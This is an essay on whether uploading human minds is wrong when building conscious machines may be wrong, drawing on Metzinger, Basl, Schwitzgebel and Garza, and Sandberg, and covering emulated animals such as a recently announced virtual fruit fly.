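# Whether it is wrong to upload human minds into machines that would be wrong to build

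## What uploading is, and why some machines are thought wrong to build

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that would copy the workings of a person's brain into a computer, with the aim of continuing the person's mind there. A separate debate concerns machines that might be conscious. Some philosophers think it would be wrong to build some of these machines, usually because the machine could suffer or its makers would treat it badly. Engineers could build such a machine and start a new mind in it, or they could build the same machine to run a model of a living person who has asked to be uploaded. If there is a good reason against creating the new mind, does it also count against uploading the existing one?

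The reasons philosophers give for thinking some machines wrong to build mostly concern the being that ends up inside and how other people behave towards it, rather than the hardware. A volunteer who has lived forty years differs a good deal from a mind that begins when somebody starts a program, so those reasons may not apply to uploading her, even though the machine is the same.

### From a brain to a running model

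The proposed method of uploading is whole brain emulation, which means modelling a particular brain in software closely enough that the model works as the brain did. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, divides the job into three steps. First, a scan has to record the brain's cells and the connections between them, which most of the workshop's participants thought would take a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software then turns the images into a model by tracing each cell from image to image, finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorting the cells into types and estimating the numbers needed to model how each one behaves. Finally, a computer runs the model, along with a simulated body and perhaps simulated surroundings.

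The running model is called an emulation. An emulation is an upload if it models a particular person and its makers intend it to continue that person's mind. The original is the biological person whose brain they scanned. A mind's substrate is the physical material that realises it, whether neurons or chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom formally define "emulation" as a stronger term than "simulation". Suppose a brain's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also depends on the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). Another system simulates the brain if, from the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if its own rule of change is also f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences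 grow, so no model could match a real brain for long under this strict definition. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a looser standard, which requires the emulation to behave within the range expected of the original if the original had been exposed to the same noise.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between emulating a mind and imitating its writing, and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write exactly as the diarist does, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

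Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that people can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They need the low-level facts about its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. This matters for the ethics because a team could build a working model with no idea how the parts produce consciousness, and so without knowing what it had made.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports that scientists expect it to take a few more decades.

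### Three routes out of the skull

Proposals differ on how to extract the information from the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three methods, and many people expect the destructive scan to become feasible first. In a destructive scan, technicians freeze the brain, take it apart layer by layer while recording where the neurons lie and how they connect, and load the result into a model. Research on brain wiring already works in roughly this way, though on a far smaller scale. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers who map a brain down to single synapses chemically preserve it after death and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick.

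A non-destructive scan would leave the original alive, with the upload running alongside, but it faces physical obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom thought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) was the only non-invasive method that might work even in theory, and they nearly ruled it out because the drift of water molecules in living tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, which is more than a thousand times coarser than the finest detail the scan must capture. X-rays strong enough to capture that detail would injure the patient. Living brains also move; in cats, each pulse of blood shifts the tissue by a tenth of a millimetre or more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought very invasive instruments, such as probes inside the blood vessels or swarms of nanomachines, might still work, while Chalmers saw no suitable technology coming soon. Those judgments are more than a decade old, but the 2025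 report gives little reason to revise them, since non-invasive methods still cannot pick out individual neurons.

The remaining route is gradual replacement. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour, replaces it and moves on to the next, until no neurons are left. The process might last hours or years, and the person might notice nothing. Some people find this reassuring because there is no single moment at which the brain stops and the computer starts. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that this route will come first, because the device would have to scan a living, changing brain and connect with it while the brain was working. Anyone who could build such a device could already use it to scan a brain by taking the brain apart.

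If uploading ever happens, the earliest uploads will probably come from brains that no longer exist. This makes any mistake more serious, because the original cannot go back.

### Dogs, chairs and a being that only sees colours

The objections to building conscious machines rest on terms that people use loosely in everyday speech. One is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Scientific American's *We Shouldn’t Try to Make Conscious Software* contrasts kicking a dog, which is wrong, with kicking a chair, which is not. The usual explanation is that the dog can feel it.

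A being could in principle be conscious without being sentient. In *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher John Basl imagines an artificial being that experiences only colour. It sees red, then blue. Neither experience makes its life go better or worse, so it has no welfare, and nobody could benefit or harm it.

Basl concludes that this being is not a moral patient. A moral patient is a being whose interests others must take into account for its own sake. Basl illustrates "for its own sake" with a dog walker, who owes it to the paying owner to look after the dog but also owes something to the dog. It would be wrong to kick the dog for no reason even if nobody owned her.

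Moral status is a looser term for the standing that a being has in moral deliberation. Basl notes that in the broadest sense, even a rock has moral status if it belongs to someone. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees. By Basl's account, the utilitarian Peter Singer gives all sentient beings equal status, while R. G. Frey, also a utilitarian, places a higher value on the lives of human adults of sound mind. Basl suspects that we could replace talk of degrees with a list of the kinds of treatment that different beings are owed, without losing anything worth saying.

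Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a moral patient. Candidates include the capacity to suffer, having desires that can go unfulfilled, and being rational. Basl avoids the dispute by confining his argument to artificial beings with capacities like those of mammals and birds, which nearly everyone accepts as moral patients on one ground or another. He also describes an artificial being with a mental life much like a human's, and says that hitting it in the face with a bat would be wrong even if people owe something extra to their own species. A working upload, if it were conscious at all, would be far closer to that being than to the one that only sees colours. Nearly all of the doubt about whether uploads would be moral patients is about whether they would be conscious.

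### The reasons against building

The simplest of several recurring objections is that the system may suffer. Sandberg raised this worry about emulations of both humans and animals in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. Another objection is that people may mistreat the system, even if its life could have gone well had they treated it better. Philosophy Now's *Artificial Consciousness Our Greatest Ethical Challenge* says the greatest ethical risks of artificial intelligence lie in what humans might do to it.

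The machine's status may also be unclear. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) points out that this uncertainty can expose artificial systems to exploitation or mislead people about what the systems are. Early versions may be botched. Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, a University of Southern California publication, considers that animal tests might wrongly suggest a transfer is safe, causing the first human trials to go horribly wrong. Lastly, the system may endanger others. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) discusses uploading a whole team of AI safety researchers at once to guard against "a rogue emulation".

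Basl's own argument helps show how strong objections of this kind are, because he states its conditions. He sees nothing intrinsically wrong with creating a conscious being, whether in a laboratory or by having children. He thinks there is a reason against it when there is a sufficient risk that the being will be a moral patient and a sufficient risk that people will mistreat it.

Nobody can precisely estimate the risk of creating a moral patient, because nobody knows what consciousness requires. Basl argues that researchers pursue the methods they think will work, and since success would bring ethical risks, they should assume it is fairly likely until they have grounds to think otherwise. He admits that this assumption may be artificial. It is the weakest step in the argument, because people have pursued many goals they had no chance of achieving. But anyone who proposes to upload a volunteer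 cannot easily object to it, because the volunteer is hoping for a conscious result.

Basl is more confident about mistreatment. The oversight that protects animals in research does not extend to artificial minds, and researchers might not recognise a moral patient if they had one. He imagines a team that sets problems for a population of programs and lets the best solvers reproduce with small mutations. The team chooses the problems to encourage consciousness to evolve. If this worked, the team would not automatically know when the first conscious program had appeared, or what was good for it. Basl would excuse the team for harms it could not have discovered, but he insists that it try to find out.

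Uploading looks different here because the makers of an upload would know a great deal about what the original person liked and feared, and could ask the upload itself if the emulation worked. That knowledge would help protect the upload from harm done in ignorance, but not from cruelty or from an employer who wanted a thousand unpaid copies.

These considerations create a presumption against creating such beings, but Basl allows several ways to override it. Researchers may show that the chance of producing a moral patient is very low, or they may take enough care to find out what the beings need and provide it. The research may also sometimes be valuable enough to justify the harm, though utilitarians will accept this more readily than Kantians. Someone who wants to upload a dying patient would only need to show that the presumption is overridden in that patient's case, not refute Basl.

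### Conscious, and the same person?

Chalmers splits the question of whether someone would survive being uploaded into two: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Theorists who tie consciousness to biology say that no upload could be conscious, while those who tie it to causal organisation say that one could. Even a conscious upload might still not be the same person. To show this, Chalmers imagines a twin who is his molecule-for-molecule duplicate. The twin has the same organisation and the same kinds of conscious states, but he and Chalmers are two people, and if someone kills Chalmers, the twin's survival does not keep him alive.

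Writers on emulation often make the same distinction. Sandberg and Bostrom list "mind emulation" and "personal identity emulation" as separate criteria of success, and decline to examine either in detail. *Replication Ethics* (2017) assumes, for simplicity, that emulations function, are conscious and preserve identity. The distinction would also make the procedure hard to test. As Viterbi Conversations in Ethics observes, a healthy mind waking up in the new medium would not prove that the transfer had worked, since it might be a different person with all of the original's memories.

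The objections to building depend to different degrees on whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. An emulation that feels nothing could still be dangerous to others. Suffering requires consciousness, but pain in an upload is just as bad if the upload is a different person from the original. Identity matters more to the comparison between creating a mind and receiving one. If the upload is conscious but is somebody else, uploading creates a new mind and is open to every objection to doing so, as well as to the objection that the original died if the scan was destructive. The machine has received an existing mind only if the upload is the person who was scanned.

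## A proposed ban on conscious machines, and whether it covers uploads

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness on what he terms "post-biotic carrier systems". He wants to prevent what he calls synthetic phenomenology, meaning conscious experience in systems that did not arise by ordinary biological reproduction. New evidence could end the ban early or extend it past 2050. He wants research into artificial suffering to continue in the meantime, though he admits that this research might produce the first machine that suffers.

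A patient who hopes to be uploaded would need a reason why such a ban should not apply to her. Whether she has one depends on how much of Metzinger's argument is about machine suffering in general and how much is about creating new beings that suffer.

### What a machine would need in order to suffer

Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a phenomenal self-model, which is a conscious representation of itself, so that it experiences a bad state as its own. Some of its states must have negative valence, meaning roughly that the system wants them to end, and these states must become part of the self-model. The self-model must also be transparent, which means the system cannot experience it as a model. He compares this to always looking through a window without seeing the window itself. Someone in a dentist's chair can tell herself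 that pain is only a signal in her nervous system, but it still hurts and seems to be happening to her.

He doesn't claim that these four conditions are jointly sufficient, but because nobody knows whether they are, he would give moral consideration to any system that meets them all. He also draws a red line much earlier, at the deliberate creation of any artificial conscious self, "however rudimentary".

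If the conditions are necessary, engineers could prevent suffering by blocking one of them. Metzinger suggests a machine whose self-model is opaque, so that it registers frustrated preferences without identifying with them. Another possibility is a machine that identifies only with awareness itself and has no sense of being a particular body with a particular past. Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman, whose work he draws on, think a machine of this kind could keep the practical benefits of consciousness, though they expect removing transparency would require more computation. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether anything could serve the function of suffering without involving suffering.

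Metzinger's safer designs are not much help with uploads, because they are options for someone inventing a mind from scratch, and an upload copies a mind that has already evolved. A healthy human brain meets all four conditions, and the purpose of an upload is to preserve what the brain does. An upload that no longer took its memories and fears to be its own might suffer much less, but few people would pay to become one. A clinic could presumably blunt an upload's pain, as anaesthetists do for patients now, though the upload would still be capable of suffering. Metzinger also speculates that rational machines might lack the human craving to go on existing, which he counts among the deepest causes of suffering. An upload would keep that craving.

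### Numbers and ignorance

Metzinger also argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. He thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering, and conscious machines might cause another that nobody could reverse. Because science has no accepted theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies regardless of hardware, he considers the risk incalculable. He concludes that taking an incalculable risk of this magnitude is unethical, and that research that does so should stop until people understand more. In Sentience Institute's interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he described the principle as always erring "on the side of caution".

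The magnitude comes from how many self-conscious machines there could be. About 108 billion people have ever lived. The number of self-conscious machines might stay at zero for centuries, or it might far exceed the number of humans, particularly if virtual agents can create more virtual agents. Metzinger estimates that at most a few million people will have directly helped decide what those machines experience.

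Metzinger (2025), in *Applied ethics*, quotes a warning from the consciousness researchers Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth that somebody might mass-produce conscious systems "with the click of a mouse". An upload is software, so copying one would be an easy way to do this, though Metzinger doesn't discuss copying minds. He proposes that researchers measure suffering by counting "negative self-model moments", the shortest episodes in which a system experiences a bad state as its own. If an upload goes through *n* of these in a day, a thousand copies in the same conditions go through 1,000*n*.

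Metzinger calls the risk incalculable but also says how large it is, which is a little odd. He presumably means that nobody can estimate the probability, while anyone can see that the worst outcomes are enormous. But the harm a ban would do is uncertain too, and if uploading could save lives, delaying it would lose some of them. He gives such losses less weight because he thinks preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. The harm might also be modest if the ban ended on schedule. A working human emulation is probably still decades away, so a moratorium until 2050 would mostly stop preparatory research, and few patients could have benefited by then.

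### Whether the wording reaches an upload

The main text of Metzinger's 2021 paper never mentions uploading or whole brain emulation, so whether his proposed ban covers uploads has to be inferred from its wording. The difficult term is "post-biotic", which Metzinger explained in 2025 with the example of brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. An organoid isn't wholly a human artefact, but it isn't natural in the usual sense either, because it has no link to the planet's evolutionary history through "the standard processes of procreation and genetic transmission". He prefers "synthetic phenomenology" to "artificial consciousness" because it leaves room for such in-between cases.

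By that test, an upload is post-biotic, because the emulation was made from a scan, even though the original person was born. Someone might object that an upload is closely tied to evolution, since every detail of its wiring comes from a brain that evolved. But Metzinger counts organoids as post-biotic even though they grow from living cells that also evolved.

The remaining words clearly apply to uploading. People who upload a volunteer are aiming at a conscious result, and even if they say they only want to preserve her behaviour, they are knowingly risking one. Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, reads Metzinger the same way and lists "WBE systems" (whole brain emulations) among the things to which people would owe moral duties on Metzinger's view. An advocate of uploading would do better to dispute that anyone is *creating* a self.

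### The charge of a category error

Krzanowski rejects the moratorium altogether. He thinks Metzinger commits a category error, which means ascribing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have, as in "The number two is blue". In his reconstruction, Metzinger starts from the fact that humans and some other animals suffer, supposes that imaginary conscious machines would be "cognitively equivalent" to humans, feelings included, and then treats this supposition as a truth about real machines that somebody might build. Krzanowski accepts speculation in philosophy but objects to basing a worldwide ban on it.

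Part of this criticism misreads Metzinger. Krzanowski says Metzinger thinks every conscious system suffers, but Metzinger says that a conscious system without a self-model cannot suffer, and he spends several pages on how to build one that doesn't. Metzinger also expects that machine pain, if there is any, might take forms completely alien to human brains, which is hard to reconcile with full equivalence. And his argument requires only that suffering be possible. Reasoning from existing minds to unbuilt ones is no more a category error than an engineer's reasoning from real bridges that an unbuilt one might collapse.

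Krzanowski has a better objection, which is that ignorance is normal in advanced AI research and ought to encourage careful study instead of a ban. He still grants "some truth" to the idea that it is safer to assume machines can suffer. Metzinger could answer that the people exposed to most research risks have at least some political voice, while the beings he is worried about don't exist yet and no country represents them.

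The charge of merely assuming equivalence to a human mind loses most of its force with uploads, because their makers are trying to achieve that equivalence. Krzanowski quotes Igor Aleksander, a researcher on machine consciousness, who points out that living things acquire drives and needs as they become conscious and that designed machines do not. A good emulation would reproduce the workings of those drives, because they are in the brain it models. Krzanowski could still deny that the emulation would feel anything, but he would need a theory of consciousness to support the denial. If he were right, the volunteer would also have no reason to be uploaded.

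### Weaker restrictions than a ban

Basl's presumption against creating conscious beings would permit more than Metzinger's moratorium, because he applies it to one research programme at a time. His test considers the risk that the being created would be a moral patient and the risk that someone would then mistreat it. He gives no formula for combining these risks, but it is natural to multiply them. If a clinic put them at one in two and one in five for its upload, the chance of wronging the upload would be one in ten. Basl doesn't say how high that chance must be to rule out a project.

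In his example of a project that fails the test, researchers inject human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping to make the brains more like ours and so obtain a cheap animal model for Parkinson's disease. They plan to care for the altered guppies exactly as they would ordinary ones. Basl considers this almost certainly unethical. If there is a significant chance that the fish will have minds much more like human minds, the researchers will owe them far more than guppies usually get. A laboratory that ran uploads under the rules for ordinary software would be making the same mistake, and it would have more reason to expect a human mind, since it would be trying to produce one.

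Better emulation makes it more likely that the upload is a moral patient, so technical progress alone strengthens the presumption. The risk of mistreatment, however, depends on laws and institutions, which people can change before anyone is uploaded. If a country gave uploads legal protection and enforced it, Basl's argument would give little reason against uploading there, but Metzinger's proposed ban would still apply.

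The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think that some possible AIs would deserve the same consideration as human beings, and their 2015 paper, *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, proposes two rules for designing them. The paper starts with ASIMO, a robot that Honda built to walk like a person. Schwitzgebel saw it at Disneyland and found it so charming that he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, although he believed it was no more conscious than his laptop. Suppose ASIMO and a human stranger both fall off a ship, and a passenger saves the robot instead of the stranger because its cries for help are so convincing. To prevent such mistakes, Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend an Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers make AIs that provoke reactions fitting their real moral status. The policy also covers the opposite mistake, where people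 care too little about a conscious being because it is ugly or lives in a simulated world with a poor interface.

Their other rule, the Excluded Middle Policy, is to create only AIs whose moral status is clear one way or the other. They imagine an AI that professes love for its friends and says "ow!" when somebody hits its toe, while the world's leading experts disagree about whether it feels anything. If people wrongly decide that it doesn't, they may commit slavery and murder without realising it, but they may sacrifice real human interests for nothing if they protect an AI that has no feelings.

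The first rule, on emotional reactions, would be difficult to apply to an upload. The upload's makers could choose its face and voice, but the original's brain would determine most of the rest. If the emulation behaved as the brain had, it would remember its wedding and plead for its life whether or not it felt anything. The family's reaction would be appropriate only if the upload were conscious, so nobody could tell whether it complied with the rule until somebody had settled whether it was conscious.

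The Excluded Middle Policy, on the other hand, would rule out uploads as long as theorists disagree about whether an upload could be conscious. Software designers can comply with the policy by making something simpler. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention Joanna Bryson, who recommends keeping robots simple enough that it would be permissible to use them as servants. A dying patient has no such option, because a simplified version of her would be a damaged one. She would lose much more under the rule than a designer would, which is a reason to consider an exception, though it does not reduce the uncertainty that the rule addresses.

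### The case for exempting people who already exist

Suppose a woman with a fatal illness asks for a destructive scan shortly before she would have died, and for a single upload. She understands that the upload might not be conscious and that she might not survive the process. Do any of the arguments for a ban apply to her?

Much of Metzinger's case for the ban seems not to apply to uploading the woman. He fears a vast increase in the number of beings that suffer, but her upload would involve one subject before the scan and at most one after it. He permits risks of suffering for very good reasons, and saving somebody's life is normally one. He also says that a genuine ethics of risk has to separate risks that self-conscious systems accept from risks imposed on systems that might not accept them, such as future conscious AI, which nobody can consult. The woman's risk is of the first kind,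 because doctors can ask her and she has agreed.

The same holds for the view that creating anyone at all needs a justification. Basl doesn't hold this view, but he acknowledges the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that there is always some moral reason against bringing a child into existence. If she is right, there is a moral reason against building machines that begin a new life, and it doesn't apply to uploads that continue an existing one.

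Gradual replacement makes the exemption look even more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that a person would keep her rights if surgeons replaced a small damaged part of her brain with an artificial part that made the same contribution to her psychology. Surgeons could repeat the operation until nothing biological remained, and the resulting artificial being would have the same rights as the original person. The argument assumes that artificial parts can preserve consciousness, which is disputed. If they can, a ban without exceptions is hard to defend, because hardly anyone would forbid the first operation and it is difficult to see which later one would count as prohibited research rather than treatment.

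Metzinger could reply that the woman's eagerness is weak evidence that she would benefit, and that a longer life would mean more suffering on balance. He believes that humans almost always choose to go on existing "even if it is not in their own interest", and he assumes that nearly all of us have minds that produce more suffering than joy over a lifetime. But he does not argue for that assumption. And although he proposes no moratorium on medicine, the reply would also count against curing her with an ordinary drug.

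A more serious limitation is that the exemption describes only the last stage of the research the ban applies to. Researchers would probably have run many emulations before hers, some of them damaged, and could rarely say they had done so for the benefit of the beings inside. So she might have a good claim to use the finished procedure even if no one had a good claim to develop it.

### If each copy is a new subject

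The exemption also assumes that nobody intends to create a new subject. But under Metzinger's wording, knowingly risking artificial consciousness is enough to fall under the ban, whatever the intention. The woman's doctors cannot rule out that the upload would be a new subject, since it might match her in every respect and still be somebody else, like the twin in Chalmers's example.

Suppose the scan were harmless, and she went home afterwards while the upload started running. If the upload were then in pain, she wouldn't feel it. Some theories of personal identity allow branching, in which one person has two or more continuers at the same time, and these might let her say that both carry on her life. But there would still be two subjects where there had been one, and if both were in pain, there would be two pains. An argument that rests on the amount of suffering depends more on how many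 subjects there are than on which is the original.

A destructive scan keeps the number down to one only if nobody runs the file a second time. The woman's consent doesn't make that any harder to do, and the next person to hold the file may not feel bound by her wishes. The reason for exempting her therefore covers only one running upload. A legislator could fairly easily write that limit into a ban by allowing one upload per person, only when the original is dying, and making it an offence to run a second, but the limit would be harder to enforce.

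Even a single upload might be somebody new. In that case the woman died, and she accepted the risks on behalf of a stranger. The stranger would have the unusual advantages of remembering that it agreed to the procedure and probably still approving of it. It would also have strong claims on whoever started it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that people who intentionally create a mind like ours take on duties resembling those of a parent, or of a god if they control its whole environment. They reject the idea that such a being owes its makers for its existence. To show why, they describe a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they would rather spend the money on a boat, and who point out that they would never have had him if they had expected to pay for his whole childhood. The same excuse would be no better coming from a company that switched off an upload to save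 money on electricity.

So the makers of an upload should be ready to justify creating it as though they were creating a new person. They could still meet Basl's conditions by ensuring that whoever woke up would be well treated, but they couldn't defend themselves solely by pointing to the patient they had hoped to save.

### Metzinger's position in 2025

In his October 2025 article, Metzinger neither repeats nor withdraws the demand for a moratorium. He still says that nobody knows whether machines will ever be conscious, and asks for "exceptional caution and humility". He cites an argument by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long that people should consider a risk even if its probability is well below 0.1 per cent, and that the chance of some AI system being conscious by 2030 is well above that.

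Metzinger now thinks the most immediate risk is that people will believe machines are conscious when they very probably aren't. He calls these beliefs "social hallucinations" and fears they could damage people's mental health and give rise to religious or populist movements for machine rights. Lifelike avatars would make this worse by triggering empathy automatically. As one simple measure, he suggests prohibiting language models from using the word "I", so that a system would have to call itself "this model".

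A machine that had a dead man's face and remembered his marriage would invite such a belief more strongly than most other machines. His widow could not easily tell whether it was a working upload or a program imitating him from his letters. Metzinger's rule about pronouns seems sensible for the imitation. But applied to a conscious upload, it would forbid a person to speak of himself as a person, so regulators would have to know which one they were dealing with before they could apply the rule fairly.

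## Emulated worms, flies and mice

Nobody is likely to attempt a human upload until similar methods have worked on smaller brains, so if emulations can suffer, the first victims will probably be emulated animals. Unlike a dying woman who asks to be uploaded, a mouse cannot consent to being emulated and would gain nothing from it.

### From 302 neurons to 86 billion

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a wiring diagram of them, or connectome, in 1986. There is still no good emulation of the worm. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of the field, blames a shortage of data in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a modeller also needs to know how each neuron behaves, which requires recordings from living animals. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it cannot move, and fewer than a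 third when it crawls freely. Existing worm models reproduce a few simple behaviours in a simulated body.

In 2024, the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of the adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

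A mouse has about 70 million neurons. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the software's tracing errors would cost another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks that five years and $100 million might be enough, a cost 70 to 200 times lower. He credits three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can pick out the connections. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, tags neurons with combinations of proteins that show up as different colours, which makes neighbouring cells easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research, cuts human checking about 80-fold.

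The lower figure is a forecast, and it depends mostly on automating proofreading. Schons reports that proofreading a single rodent neuron still costs about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. In the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse connectome will cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

A full emulation needs far more than a connectome, and Schons offers rough estimates for that too.

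| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Schons's estimate for a convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain | three to eight years, about $100 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2 per cent of the brain | 2030s, about $1 billion |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked | late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |

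He warns that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human. Confident forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised to simulate a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*.

Both the 2025 report and Schons's essay leave the ethics to others, although this research already kills animals. The most useful data come from recording a living animal's neurons and then slicing up its brain. After hundreds of attempts, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva and then scanned its brain.

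### The simulated fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly and declared that it had uploaded a real one. The chief executive's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg 2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for a very simple brain model. The model includes the connections between neurons, the strength of each connection, estimated from its number of synapses, and whether each neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires if the total reaches a threshold. In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats.

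Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how this worked. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the model, and the activity spreads through the connectome. The program uses the activity of a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry signals from the brain towards the body, to move the virtual body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again after 15 milliseconds.

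Much of the fly's behaviour, however, does not come from the connectome. Eon uses only a handful of the more than a thousand descending neurons in a real fly, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one would affect the body. The leg movements come from separate controllers trained to imitate walking flies. The video shows activity in the visual system, but this activity barely affects what the fly does, and Eon itself calls it "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

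*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the whole connectome were replaced by a short script: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) objects that the model combines data from several animals, so it could not be an upload of any particular fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and says he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

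The digital sphinx in that headline is an experiment that uses a worm's brain to control a fly's body. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, fed signals from a virtual fly's body at random into the 82 sensory neurons of a simulated worm connectome. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Worms have no legs, but the combination walked very much like a fly. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning happened in the artificial network between the worm's neurons and the legs. The journal's reviewers wanted more extensive analyses but judged the evidence for the basic claim solid.

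The fly connectome is still useful. Shiu's earlier brain model, which had no body, predicted fairly well which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. But lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model works as the animal's brain does. TechYes reports that Andregg nevertheless thinks the virtual fly is "conscious in a limited sense". If he believes that, he should also have a view on how people ought to treat it.

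### Sandberg's principle

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge reports the principle, people should assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. Researchers would owe an emulated mouse or worm whatever they owe the real animal, which most people think is very little in the worm's case.

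The argument for this is that researchers who treat an emulated mouse gently only waste some effort if it feels nothing, whereas researchers who wrongly assume it feels no pain may torture it thousands of times without noticing. Sandberg told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so he wants a rule that researchers can follow without settling the matter. His rule is more permissive than Schwitzgebel and Garza's Excluded Middle Policy, which would forbid making the mouse while experts disagree about its status. Someone certain that no software can feel anything will see no point in either rule.

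### A painful experiment in software

In one common test of whether a drug relieves pain, a technician injects an irritant into a mouse's paw and times how long the mouse licks it, with and without the drug. A company with a good mouse emulation, which is far beyond what anyone can build today, could instead load the saved emulation, activate the nerve fibres that the irritant would activate, and change the model's receptors as the drug would.

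Under Sandberg's principle, researchers have to answer the questions an animal ethics committee would ask. They must show that the result is worth the pain and that no milder test would do. They also cannot get around a refusal by running the experiment on an emulation instead. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which introduces a talk by Sandberg, suggests that an experiment too painful for a real animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

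Sandberg also thinks that a software laboratory could limit harm in ways that an ordinary one can't. He proposes virtual painkillers, which he says might be "way better" than real ones, according to an article on MacSurfer. A real drug spreads through the whole body and has side effects, but a programmer could silence only chosen neurons. He also suggests leaving the pain systems out of the model. Gizmodo reports that he wants virtual animals to have a good quality of life, which for a mouse would presumably mean bedding, company and somewhere to hide.

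Giving painkillers at the start would ruin the paw test, because the test measures pain. But researchers could switch off the emulated mouse's pain once they had their measurement, perhaps after five minutes, whereas a real mouse would go on hurting. In a study of how bones heal, they could block the pain from the beginning, because the result doesn't require it. Virtual pain relief would therefore help most in experiments where pain is a side effect.

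Blocking the pain may also be harder than it sounds. The article on MacSurfer argues that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. But if Sandberg and Bostrom are right, people could copy a brain without understanding it. A team could probably find the fibres that carry signals from an injured paw and silence them. But fear and breathlessness depend on circuits deeper in the brain, which the team might have copied without knowing what they do. Checking that the mouse had stopped licking its paw wouldn't be enough either, since the team might have disabled the licking without stopping the pain.

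Software also makes the experiment easy to repeat. If the company used twenty real mice for half an hour each, it would cause at most ten hours of pain. If it ran the emulation 10,000 times to compare doses, it might cause 5,000 hours. Committees normally expect researchers to use as few animals as they can, so treating the emulation like the animal would mean running it as few times as they can. The researchers might need fewer runs than a normal laboratory needs mice, because every run can start from the same mouse, but they would then learn only how the drug affects that mouse.

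At the end of a run, researchers could delete the mouse and reload the file from before the injection. The reloaded mouse would remember nothing, but the earlier pain would still have happened. Death is less clear-cut, and BioEdge raises the question of whether an emulated animal is really dead if identical copies of it exist. If one of those copies later goes on living, the mouse seems to lose only a bad half hour of its life. If nobody ever opens the file again, the file doesn't seem to do the mouse any good.

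### Crude models

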